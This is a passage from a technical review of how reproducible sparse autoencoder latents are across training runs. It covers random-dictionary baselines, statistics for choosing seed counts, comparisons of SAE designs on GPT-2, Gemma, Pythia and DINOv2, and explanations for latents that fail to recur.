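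A method designed to make runs agree needs its own test on a model with random weights. If its runs agree as well on that model as on the trained one, the agreement comes from the method or the text rather than from anything the trained model learned.

### Test the measures on random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and made parts of the SAE random instead. They first used synthetic data to show why good reconstruction is weak evidence. Each data point combined about 20 of 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, and the SAEs had the correct size and sparsity. When all directions were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs had an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the directions (BatchTopK found three), while TopK recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, all four designs had an explained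 variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

On real activations, they compared trained SAEs with three restricted versions. A frozen decoder keeps its random starting atoms and trains everything else. A soft-frozen decoder lets each atom move, but only as far as a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its start. A frozen encoder keeps random detecting vectors and learns the thresholds and atoms. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160, the averages over three seeds were:

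| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen version also had an average interpretation score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs and that current measures cannot confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

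No single baseline does well on everything, so saying that the baselines "match" the trained SAE is too strong. The frozen decoder comes closest on sparse probing but is far behind on RAVEL, and the soft-frozen decoder has the opposite pattern. Across all the models and layers Korznikov and colleagues tested, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 of sparse probing and 20 of 30 of RAVEL. The baselines also had a small advantage in tuning, because the researchers tried two kinds of random vectors for the frozen decoder and the frozen encoder and used the better one in the main results.

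The soft-frozen decoder isn't really random either, because training can give each atom a large learned component. An atom with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any perpendicular direction, and in 2,304 dimensions nearly every direction is almost perpendicular. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an atom has practically no chance of starting close enough to reach a given concept's exact direction, but this doesn't rule out partial alignment. Their stricter version is more convincing because its minimum similarity of 0.95 limits the learned component to at most 0.31, yet sparse probing only fell to 0.637 and RAVEL to 0.681.

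The frozen decoder is especially useful for studies of stability. If every run starts from the same random atoms and never changes them, the agreement between the runs' atoms is exactly 1. This dictionary has learned no directions, yet its sparse probing score is only 0.029 below that of a trained SAE. A study that used shared starts and measured quality only by sparse probing would therefore find it perfectly stable and almost as good as the trained SAE. Measuring explained variance would reveal the problem, since it drops from 0.852 for the trained SAE to 0.570 for the frozen decoder.

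These baselines also help readers judge the size of a loss. If a stabilizing method lowers the sparse probing score from 0.721 to 0.701, the 3% drop is about two thirds of the gap between a trained dictionary and a random one. Each quality score should therefore appear next to the score of a frozen decoder with the same size and L0.

### Choose the number of seeds

If a latent has a probability p of reappearing in another run, it matches in all of N comparison runs with probability p to the power N. A rule that calls a latent stable only if it matches everywhere therefore becomes stricter with every added run:

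| True reappearance probability | Matches in both of 2 runs | Matches in all of 10 | Matches in at least 8 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

So a paper with three seeds could report far more "stable" latents than a paper with eleven, even if their SAEs were equally reproducible. With two comparison runs, a quarter of the latents that recur only half the time would also pass. Requiring eight matches out of ten separates the rows much better.

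With N comparison runs, the estimated probability has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). For p = 0.8, this is 0.28 with two runs, 0.13 with ten and 0.04 with 95. Ten runs are enough to distinguish a latent that usually recurs from one that rarely does, but reducing the standard error to 0.05 at p = 0.8 requires 64 runs.

An average over the whole dictionary needs fewer runs, but its precision is easy to overstate. Five runs give ten pairs, and each run is in four of them. Suppose one run went badly. The six pairs without it have a similarity of 0.8 and the four pairs with it have 0.5, so the average is 0.68. Treating the ten pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.05, which is too small because the four low scores all come from the same bad run, and a new set of five runs might contain no bad runs or two.

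Leaving out one run at a time gives a more honest figure:

1. Remove one run and average the remaining six pairs. This gives 0.80 without the bad run and 0.65 without any one of the others.
2. Subtract the mean of these five averages (0.68) from each, square the differences and add them up. The sum is 0.12² + 4 × 0.03² = 0.018.
3. Multiply by (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of runs, and take the square root. This gives √(0.8 × 0.018) = 0.12.

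The true uncertainty is more than twice the naive figure. Computing a standard error over thousands of latents from two runs is even worse, because it measures only how precisely those two runs were compared. The same problem arises when one anchor run is compared with many others, since the anchor may be unusual. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with five different anchors.

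For quality scores, each trained SAE is one observation, however many latents or texts go into its score. Huang and colleagues follow this rule in their error bars and significance tests. Three seeds per method are enough to detect only large differences. In the table of frozen baselines, the sparse probing scores had standard deviations of 0.026 for the trained SAE and 0.014 for the frozen decoder. With three seeds each, a test would reliably detect a gap only if it were about 0.05 or more. The measured gap of 0.029 was not significant, but this is little evidence that the two are equal. Five seeds per method are a reasonable minimum for comparing averages. A claim that a method does not reduce quality should come with a confidence interval that excludes any loss large enough to matter.

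### Reporting checklist

| Report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Whether starting weights, batch order and data sample vary | Comparing scores from tests of different difficulty |
| Distance between runs from step 0 to the end | Mistaking a shared start for convergence, or slow training for instability |
| Dictionary size, training tokens, and results at several L0 values | Crediting the method with an effect of size, sparsity or training time |
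| Centring, scaling, and the coordinates of the atoms | Inflated similarities, or false mismatches between pipelines |
| Number of settings tried per method, and new seeds for the final scores | Mistaking the luckiest trial for a better method |
| Definition and share of dead latents, with agreement for all and for live latents | A ranking that depends on which latents count |
| Agreement and interpretation scores on a random-weight model | Attributing structure in the text or the method to the network's learning |
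| Quality scores of a frozen random decoder | Overlooking that a small drop removes most of what training added |
| Number of runs, and the rule for calling a latent stable | Comparing stable shares that depend on the number of runs |
| Uncertainty across runs, not across pairs or latents | False precision from reusing the same few runs |

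## What stability costs across existing designs

Published comparisons of the standard methods meet only some of these conditions, but they repeatedly show that the methods with the closest agreement between runs reconstruct the activations least well. How much reconstruction worsens for a given gain in stability depends heavily on the design, though, and some of the most striking numbers may have other causes.

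### Matrix factorization and SAEs on DINOv2

Fel and colleagues compared two kinds of NMF with three kinds of SAE on the vision model DINOv2. Each dictionary had 2,000 atoms and used about 200 of them per input. Stability here is the average Hungarian similarity between runs, and R² is explained variance in percent.

| Method | Stability | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4 |
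| L1 SAE | 0.710 | 83.9 |
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.539 | 89.9 |

The two columns rank the methods in exactly opposite order. Fel and colleagues found the same split between stable NMF and better-reconstructing SAEs on three other vision models. (Their relaxed archetypal SAE seems to escape the trade-off, with a stability of 0.927 and an R² of 89.3, but that claim needs a test of its own.)

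The semi-NMF row is weak evidence that stability requires such a large loss in reconstruction quality. Semi-NMF requires non-negative codes but leaves the atoms free. Every SAE in the table also meets that requirement, so the best semi-NMF solution with the same number of active atoms should reconstruct about as well as the SAEs or better. An R² of 67.4 suggests that training ended far from that solution. Fel and colleagues trained both NMF methods by gradient descent with an L1 penalty, which also shrinks the codes. Convex NMF, by contrast, builds its atoms from weighted sums of data points, and that constraint may explain some of its loss in reconstruction quality.

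If the NMF dictionaries were poorly optimized, their starting atoms matter a great deal. Fel and colleagues describe the optimizer and the penalty but not the starting atoms. NMF software often starts from a clustering or a singular value decomposition of the data, which can give every run nearly the same initial dictionary. If those dictionaries then changed little, the runs would end with high stability and low R², as in the table. Until someone repeats the comparison with starting atoms known to differ, the NMF scores can't be taken as evidence that the data determine the dictionary.

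A direction shared by all atoms would not be enough to explain the scores. The semi-NMF dictionary has a stable rank of 5.38, so its strongest direction accounts for at most 19% of the atoms' squared length. Adding a shared component of that size to the TopK atoms would raise their stability only from 0.54 to about 0.63.

The three SAEs make a cleaner comparison because none had dead latents. The L1 SAE scored 0.17 higher than TopK on stability but 5.6 points lower on R², while JumpReLU did about as well as TopK on both. Each score comes from four runs that differed only in the random seed.

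### Five SAE designs on GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues compared five SAE designs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and different starting atoms in every run. As before, a stable latent has a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and an unstable one has a match in at most 5%. HierarchicalTopK is a variant of TopK that trains one dictionary to reconstruct each input both from its few strongest latents and from the full set.

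| Design | L0 | EV | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
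| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

At nearly the same L0 (62 and 64), the share of latents that are stable is 29 percentage points higher in the L1 SAE than in the TopK SAE. The L1 SAE's explained variance is lower (0.833 versus 0.892), so it leaves about 55% more variance unexplained.

Matching the two designs on EV instead halves the gap in stable latents to 15 points, with the L1 SAE at an EV of 0.856 and the TopK SAE at 0.862. The L1 SAE also needs 91 active latents per input to reach that EV, compared with 32 for the TopK SAE. Someone who has to read through the active latents for each input would notice that difference more than a small loss of EV.

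Some of the L1 SAE's loss may be avoidable. Refitting the codes after training would undo part of the shrinkage from the penalty without changing the atoms, so this stability score would stay the same. Shrinkage also may not be what makes L1 runs agree, since Paulo and Belrose found that Gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more between seeds than TopK SAEs did, even though the gated design is meant to avoid shrinkage.

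The cost of better reconstruction also differs within each design. These figures compare the sparsest and densest version of each:

| Design | Gain in EV | Loss of stable latents | Points lost per point of EV |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, L0 32 to 80 | 4.0 points | 12.0 points | 3.0 |
| L1, L0 62 to 91 | 2.3 points | 4.6 points | 2.0 |
| JumpReLU, L0 29 to 93 | 6.1 points | 2.2 points | 0.4 |

JumpReLU loses very little stability as it becomes denser. At its densest setting, it has the same EV as TopK with k = 80 and about 620 unstable latents, compared with 1,930 for TopK, though it uses 93 latents per input rather than 80. At sparse settings, JumpReLU has a lower EV than TopK and is hardly more stable.

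HierarchicalTopK is also more stable than a fixed trade-off between EV and stability would allow. Its EV of 0.876 is between those of TopK at k = 32 and k = 48, but its share of stable latents is 9.7 points higher than TopK's at k = 32 and 15.6 points higher than at k = 48. BatchTopK's results are almost identical to TopK's. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the hard limit on active latents causes the instability, whether it applies to each token or to a whole batch.

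The GPT-2 results show that two SAEs can reconstruct equally well but differ a lot in stability. JumpReLU isn't necessarily better in general, though, because it had no advantage on DINOv2. The table also covers only one layer of one small model. Gaps of less than about eight points are not very reliable, because the two stable shares that Gerasimov and colleagues report for their main TopK setting differ by about that much.

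### Sparsity, dictionary size and layer

Paulo and Belrose found that stability declines with larger k on Pythia-160M, as it does on GPT-2. But a very small k can also reduce stability. Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with k from 20 to 640 and kept the setting with the highest PW-MCC. On Pythia-160M this was k = 20, the smallest they tried, but on Gemma-2-2B it was k = 80, and runs with k = 20 or 40 agreed less with each other.

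Song and colleagues think that an SAE with too few active latents has to merge concepts or leave some out. They tested this on synthetic data with 40 known directions in eight dimensions, eight of which were active at a time. Recovery was best with eight active latents (k = 8), dropped steeply at lower k and declined slowly at higher k. They therefore advise anyone unsure of the true sparsity to set k to about 1.2 to 1.5 times their estimate.

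That advice is based on an unusual test case. Any eight independent directions span an eight-dimensional space, so each data point could equally be a mixture of many other sets of eight. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions and far fewer active concepts relative to their dimension. Song and colleagues also suggest using PW-MCC to choose k. This could be a bad rule on its own, because on GPT-2 the k with the most stable latents also had the lowest EV. Setting a minimum EV first avoids this problem.

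Dictionary size has a less regular effect. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow, and they conclude that SAEs diverge with scale. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of several sizes on three models:

| Model and layer | Unstable, 16,384 latents | Unstable, 65,536 latents | Stable, 16,384 latents | Stable, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 4 | 21.9% | 8.8% | 33.9% | 38.7% |
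| GPT-2, 7 | 8.0% | 5.1% | 44.7% | 43.2% |
| GPT-2, 10 | 3.1% | 4.0% | 48.4% | 43.3% |
| Pythia-160M, 4 | 13.6% | 4.9% | 42.1% | 63.4% |
| Pythia-160M, 7 | 6.2% | 46.8% | 51.3% | 31.6% |
| Pythia-160M, 10 | 6.4% | 11.4% | 46.1% | 45.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 7 | 4.2% | 2.1% | 65.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 | 1.3% | 2.4% | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 18 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 68.1% | 50.9% |

The stable share fell in seven of the nine cases, which mostly agrees with Paulo and Belrose. But the larger dictionaries have four times as many latents, so the number of stable latents rose in every case. Even on layer 7 of Pythia, by far the worst case, the number rose from about 8,400 to 20,700. A larger dictionary can therefore help a team that wants as many reusable latents as possible, even though a latent picked at random is usually less likely to recur.

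In GPT-2 and Gemma, later layers had fewer unstable latents. The choice of layer can affect stability as much as the choice of SAE design. With 16,384 latents, moving from layer 4 to layer 10 of GPT-2 raised the share of stable latents by 14.5 percentage points, the same as L1's lead over TopK at similar explained variance.

Pythia did not follow this trend consistently. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap was nearly constant across its middle layers and lower in its early layers and last layer. They also found that SAEs on the output of a feedforward layer overlapped more than SAEs on the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. This held for GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small language model, but not for Pythia. A stability score from one layer is therefore a poor baseline for a new method tested on another layer.

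### More training data

Training on more tokens generally raises agreement and, unlike a smaller k or an L1 penalty, doesn't obviously worsen reconstruction. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable latents on GPT-2 plateaued near 8% and stayed there up to 10 billion tokens, ten times their usual amount. More training of the same kind seems unlikely to stabilize the remaining 1,300 or so latents.

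Much shorter training runs can look finished by other measures. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four SAE designs on three language models with 5, 25, 50 or 500 million activations. They matched the latents of each smaller run to those of the 500-million run. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B, where "shared" follows the strict rule of Paulo and Belrose and "same partner" drops that rule's similarity threshold.

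| Activations | L1, same partner | L1, shared | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Reconstruction changed much less over the same range. For one L1 SAE with 16,384 latents, recovered cross-entropy was 0.993 after 5 million activations and 0.995 after 500 million. High scores are easy to reach on this metric, and the remaining loss was still about 40% higher in the shorter run. Sparse probing scores also stayed close to the reference, while absorption and automated interpretation scores showed no consistent trend. Stopping training when the quality scores level off may therefore produce a dictionary that works well but whose individual latents would change with more training.

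When Ghosh and colleagues picked activations that were far apart instead of sampling at random, interpretation scores improved in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction got worse.

Ghosh and colleagues compare a short run with a long one, whereas stability is usually measured between runs of equal length. Their runs may also have had the same starting weights. In two of the three matched pairs they list, the latent has the same number in both SAEs (2782 matches 2782, and 1507 matches 1507). This would be extremely unlikely with independent starts and at least 16,384 latents. A shared start would especially inflate the "same partner" figures, since a latent that has moved only partway during training still resembles its copy in the other run.

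It is also unclear whether the improvement comes from more data or more training steps. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of steps fixed and used each selected activation once. With their batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations last for about 2,400 steps and 500 million for about 244,000, so the two statements can't both be true. If the short runs had a hundredth of the steps, training longer on the same small set of activations might give much better agreement. Either way, good reconstruction doesn't show that the latents have settled, because it comes well before they do.

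### Whether TopK or L1 SAEs are more stable

The studies disagree on which of the two most common designs is more stable:

| Study | Model | Measure | L1 | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fel and colleagues | DINOv2 | Hungarian similarity | 0.710 | 0.542 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Stable latents at similar L0 | 81.0% | 52.2% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | PW-MCC | 0.474 | 0.818 |
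| Song and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | PW-MCC | 0.572 | 0.790 |

Paulo and Belrose's GPT-2 results also favour L1. In the data study, the L1 SAE had more shared latents than BatchTopK at every budget, but its lead shrank from 26 points to 18 as the budget grew. Part of L1's advantage may therefore come from faster convergence.

Song and colleagues chose the setting with the highest PW-MCC separately for each design, so their SAEs differ in L0 and possibly in EV. Their TopK SAE on Pythia had only 20 active latents, and a low k favours TopK. The low k alone probably doesn't explain the reversal, because on GPT-2 even a TopK SAE with k = 32 scored well below both L1 SAEs.

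Dead latents are a more promising explanation, because they have no match across runs that start from different atoms. Song and colleagues report that their L1 SAE had many more latents that rarely or never activated, and that these lowered its average. In their TopK SAE on Pythia, over 99% of the latents were active.

A rough calculation shows how many dead latents the explanation needs. Suppose the live L1 latents on Pythia agreed as well as the TopK latents, at 0.818, and the dead ones only at the chance level of about 0.14. If q is the dead share, then

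0.474 = (1 − q) × 0.818 + q × 0.14

and q is about 0.51. The same calculation for Gemma, where chance is about 0.09, gives 0.31. So between a third and half of the L1 latents would have to be dead for the two designs to tie, and more for L1 to lead. Shares that large are plausible for SAEs without good countermeasures.

The other studies fit this account. The L1 SAE of Fel and colleagues had no dead latents. Gerasimov and colleagues used an extra loss term to revive dead latents, and only 0.3% of the latents in their sparser L1 SAE were unstable. Since a latent stuck near its random start would count as unstable, at most about 50 of the 16,384 could have been stuck there. In both studies, the L1 SAE was more stable than TopK, but it had lower EV or more active latents. The evidence therefore favours L1 for stability when its latents stay alive, but it isn't conclusive because the studies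 also differ in model, layer and measure.

Song and colleagues also argue for TopK from a theorem on dictionary learning. If no activation can be written in two different ways with k atoms, then two dictionaries that perfectly reconstruct suitable data with k atoms per input must be the same, apart from the order and scale of their atoms. They argue that TopK training pushes an SAE towards these conditions because it fixes k exactly and minimizes reconstruction error.

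Real SAEs are far from meeting the theorem's conditions. The TopK SAEs on GPT-2 leave about a tenth of the variance unexplained, so their reconstruction is far from perfect. The theorem's data set also contains k times the square of the number of ways to choose k latents, which is more than 10¹³⁰ examples for k = 20 and 16,384 latents. A smaller set might be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that, so it doesn't show which design is more stable on real activations.

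A much easier check would be to rescore the existing Pythia dictionaries of Song and colleagues using only live latents. If the L1 score rose to about 0.8 or higher, dead latents would explain the conflict. If it stayed near 0.5, the cause would have to be something else, such as the layer or the choice of settings.

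## Why runs disagree, and what a latent that does not recur means

Dead latents explain only part of the disagreement between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues took measures against dead latents, but roughly a tenth of the latents in their main GPT-2 experiment were still unstable. An unstable latent could be noise, a real concept that the other runs missed, or one of several equally good ways to describe something that every run found. Only noise is safe to throw away, so it matters which explanation is right.

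### Two sets of atoms for one plane

In the colour-wheel example, one run had atoms for red, green and blue (A1 to A3 below), and another had atoms for yellow, cyan and magenta (B1 to B3). If no direction in the plane is special, the data give no reason to prefer either set:

```
        A2      B1
          \    /
           \  /
    B2 -----+----- A1
           /  \
          /    \
        A3      B3
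```

Neighbouring atoms are 60 degrees apart. The first run encodes an activation of length 1.73 that points halfway between A1 and B1 as 2·A1 + A2, and the second encodes it as 2·B1 + B3. Both reconstructions are exact and use two latents with coefficients that sum to 3, so the runs score the same on reconstruction error and the usual sparsity measures. No A atom matches a B atom, but every B atom lies in the plane that the A atoms span. The data therefore determine the plane but not which atoms a run learns within it.

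In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that many concepts allow this kind of freedom because they vary continuously. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that activations for ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week lie along curves or curved surfaces. Moving an activation along such a curve changed the model's predictions smoothly.

An SAE can represent a curve with a few atoms that span the space around it, or it can tile the curve with atoms that each respond to one stretch. Two runs might tile the same curve with boundaries in different places, so their atoms would differ even though both sets cover the whole curve. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE and found a mixture of the two solutions. Reconstructing a curve took many more latents than its space has dimensions, and the latents responded to overlapping stretches.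 For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents for the last digit and others for the decade.

Bhalla and colleagues propose this as an explanation for disagreement between seeds, but they don't present it as a measured cause. It also seems more plausible for some concepts than for others. The week has an obvious division into seven days, with one latent for each, whereas a range of temperatures has no obvious points at which to divide it.

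### Merged and missing concepts

Runs can also divide concepts differently. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE might learn nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one. Training for sparsity favours the nine-latent solution because it uses fewer latents per input.

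To find out what larger dictionaries add, Leask and colleagues added latents one at a time from a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents to one with 768. When a latent's best match in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity below 0.7, adding the latent usually reduced the reconstruction error, so the smaller SAE had missed something. Adding latents with closer matches usually increased the error because it duplicated information in the reconstruction. Some latents in larger SAEs were close to several latents in a smaller one, which suggests that the larger SAE had merged them. Leask and colleagues also trained SAEs on the atoms of other SAEs, and one of these split an "Einstein" latent into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

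Their SAEs differed in size, so the results don't directly explain disagreement between seeds. But two runs of equal size could differ in the same ways. One may have a latent for "blue square" where the other has one for "blue", and if neither has enough latents for every concept, they may leave out different ones. The insertion test could also settle individual cases between seeds. It is more informative than a fixed similarity threshold, since Leask and colleagues had to lower theirs from 0.7 to 0.4 for SAEs on Gemma 2. A best match of 0.5 might therefore mean a missing concept in one model and a redundant latent in another.

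Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic that SAEs can find a unique set of concepts. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K atoms from a fixed list, and that every combination of K atoms occurs at many different relative strengths. They also assume a condition that ensures each activation has only one sparse code. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can reconstruct every activation exactly with fewer than K active atoms, and that any smaller dictionary needs at least 2K for some activations.

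If a blue square always combines "blue" and "square" in the same proportion, their sum always points in one direction, and a single latent can represent it. If the proportion varies, the sums fill a wedge between the two atoms. One latent covers only a single ray of that wedge, so merging the concepts makes reconstruction worse. Whether the theorem applies to a real network therefore depends on how freely the strengths of its concepts vary, which nobody knows in general.

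The theory also predicts that a dictionary too small for the whole list will contain the most common atoms, if its sparsity is right and training gets close to the best possible loss. Experiments on two text-embedding models partly support this. About 70% of the latents in 4,096-latent SAEs had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. But in some hierarchies, a general concept faded as the dictionary grew and returned at the largest sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents. If the theory is right, runs should agree on common concepts and differ mainly on rare ones near the cut-off, which fits the finding that rare latents recur less.

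### Training that ends in different places

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss function, which is not convex and so has many local minima. The starting weights determine which one a run reaches. This is compatible with all the explanations above. For instance, the A and B dictionaries in the drawing are two minima with the same loss. A run can also end in a minimum with a higher loss. Better training could fix that, but it gives no basis for choosing between equally good dictionaries.

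The nine-seed experiment is weak evidence about which case is more common. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the slow decline in unmatched latents significantly better than one that goes to zero. If all runs drew their latents from one finite list, enough runs would exhaust it, and the decline would reach zero. Atoms that can rotate within a plane or shift along a curve would keep producing new variants. But nine runs are too few to extrapolate confidently, and latents stuck near their random starting weights would also keep some latents unmatched.

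### What stable and unstable latents do

Gerasimov and colleagues found clear differences between stable and unstable latents:

| | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of tokens on which a latent is active | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Explanations that contain "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Explanations that contain "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| Effective rank of the atoms, divided by 768 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.59–0.65 |

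They tested how much each group matters by setting some of its latents to zero (masking). Stable latents are active more often, so masking equal numbers would bias the comparison. For each N, they instead masked either N random stable latents or 4N random unstable ones, and repeated the draw ten times. At the average frequencies in the table, the masked unstable latents have about 1.6 times as many activations as the masked stable ones (4 × 0.18/0.44). Masking the stable latents still reduced explained variance much more. It also worsened GPT-2's next-token predictions far more when the masked reconstructions replaced the original activations.

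This is good evidence that unstable latents matter little on average. But an average over ordinary text barely reflects a latent that is active on one token in 10,000, however important it may be on that token. Unstable directions also have some use in reconstruction. When Gerasimov and colleagues built an SAE from atoms that recur in many runs, brief further training shifted some of those atoms towards directions that recur less.

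According to their explanations, unstable latents often respond to surface text, such as "Tro" or "wr" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often respond to a construction such as "so as to", or to a class of words such as reflexive pronouns. Stable latents were about 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to get a perfect interpretation score. Given only the explanations of 100 latents, half of them stable, GPT-5 correctly identified 88 as stable or unstable.

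A surface pattern is still a poor reason to call a latent unstable. The keyword counts cover 6,547 stable latents and 1,020 unstable ones, so about 740 stable explanations contain "substring", compared with about 400 unstable ones. The rate is higher among unstable latents, possibly because text contains more word fragments than a dictionary has room for, so different runs could learn different real fragments.

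### How far a shared subspace explains instability

Gerasimov and colleagues favour another explanation, in which runs choose different atoms within the same region of activation space. Comparing sets of equal size, they found that unstable atoms spread over fewer effective dimensions than stable ones. They then tested whether these dimensions carry over between runs. With the unstable atoms of one run as the rows of X, and P as the projection onto the r main directions of another run's unstable atoms, they computed

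share captured = ‖XP‖² / ‖X‖²

For the A and B atoms in the drawing, this share is 1 with r = 2. On GPT-2, the directions from one run captured nearly as much of a second run's unstable atoms as the second run's own directions did. A simple classifier given only an atom's coordinates also identified unstable atoms with an F1 of about 0.7, and it did almost as well on runs it was not trained on.

The shared subspace has an effective rank of 0.59 to 0.65 times 768, or about 450 to 500 dimensions. A 450-dimensional subspace contains, on average, 59% of the squared length of a random direction, so agreement on a subspace this large is much weaker evidence than agreement on a plane would be. Two runs may also use the same subspace to represent different things.

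To show that the mechanism can work, Gerasimov and colleagues ran a synthetic test with 100 true atoms in 32 dimensions, 80 in general position and 20 confined to one plane (a rank-2 block). Each data point was the sum of eight atoms, and they trained TopK SAEs with k = 8 from several seeds. Latents for the 80 atoms in general position recurred in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 atoms in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. The subspaces spanned by the latents for those 20 atoms were still more similar across runs than random subspaces.

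A free choice of atoms within the plane cannot explain a value as low as that 0.25. At the 0.7 threshold, one atom matches about a quarter of all directions in a plane. If each run placed 20 atoms there at random angles, over 99% of them would have a match in another run. The learned atoms must have bunched together or pointed partly out of the plane.

The synthetic data also contained enough information to locate the 20 atoms. Gerasimov and colleagues selected examples with one active unstable latent, subtracted the contributions of all other latents, and clustered the remainders. The cluster centres were substantially closer to the true atoms than the SAE's own atoms had been. In this test, then, the SAE missed atoms that could be found from the data, unlike the case of a plane with no special directions, where there are no particular atoms to find. The procedure isn't a remedy for real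 SAEs, because it requires the number of atoms to be specified, and it didn't improve explained variance even in the synthetic test.

Gerasimov and colleagues claim only that a shared subspace is one mechanism, not that it produces every unstable latent. Their groups depend on the 5% and 95% cut-offs and on the matching threshold, although the main trends held when they varied these.

### Predicting stability from one run

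*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* describes a way to identify stable latents with less compute. The study used TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M. It computed six statistics for each latent from a single run and trained a simple classifier to predict whether the latent recurs in two other runs. It measured success by AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

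| Statistic | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activation frequency | 0.610 |
| Average strength when active | 0.780 |
| Rise in reconstruction error when the latent is removed | 0.802 |
| Neighbour crowding | 0.816 |
| All six, including the encoder's norm and bias | 0.869 |

Neighbour crowding is the average cosine similarity between an atom and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Atoms in crowded regions recurred more than isolated ones. The researchers had expected isolated atoms to recur more, since a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to choose a different atom.

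The stable latents in crowded regions were the same latents across runs, not arbitrary directions from a shared subspace. When the researchers randomly rotated the other run's dictionary, which preserves its crowding, no pair reached the 0.7 threshold, so crowding alone does not explain the matches. The activity of stable latents and their best matches also had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, compared with at most 0.03 for second-best matches.

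This finding is compatible with the low effective rank of unstable atoms on GPT-2. Atoms confined to 450 dimensions can still be far apart, and stable atoms can form tight clusters that together span more dimensions.

The classifier works best on SAEs similar to those it was trained on. Trained on Pythia-70M, it scored 0.846 on Pythia-160M. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772 with rescaled statistics and 0.414, worse than guessing, without rescaling. A classifier trained on SAEs that had seen 50 million tokens scored only 0.697 on SAEs that had seen a billion. The task was also easier than judging an arbitrary latent, because the researchers left out latents that recurred in only one of the two other runs and those with fewer than 100 activations in 1.31 million tokens. The classifier's scores can help researchers decide which latents to examine first, but they can't replace further runs when a conclusion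 depends on a particular latent.

### Whether stability is a sign of quality

Although many latents without a counterpart were interpretable, Paulo and Belrose found that latents shared by more runs had better interpretation scores on average. Proteins allow a stricter test because biologists have already labelled many of the concepts. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, used SAEs on Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. They defined a latent's stability as its average similarity to its matches in two other runs.

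For each known concept in each of 21 layers, they picked the latent that matched it best. Over these 735 latents, stability had a correlation of 0.51 with how well the latent recovered its concept. But much of this came from differences between types of concept:

| Type of concept | Average F1 | Shared with both other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the amino acid | 0.84 | 56% |
| Local shape of the protein chain | 0.67 | 16% |
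| Annotated biological function | 0.21 | 15% |

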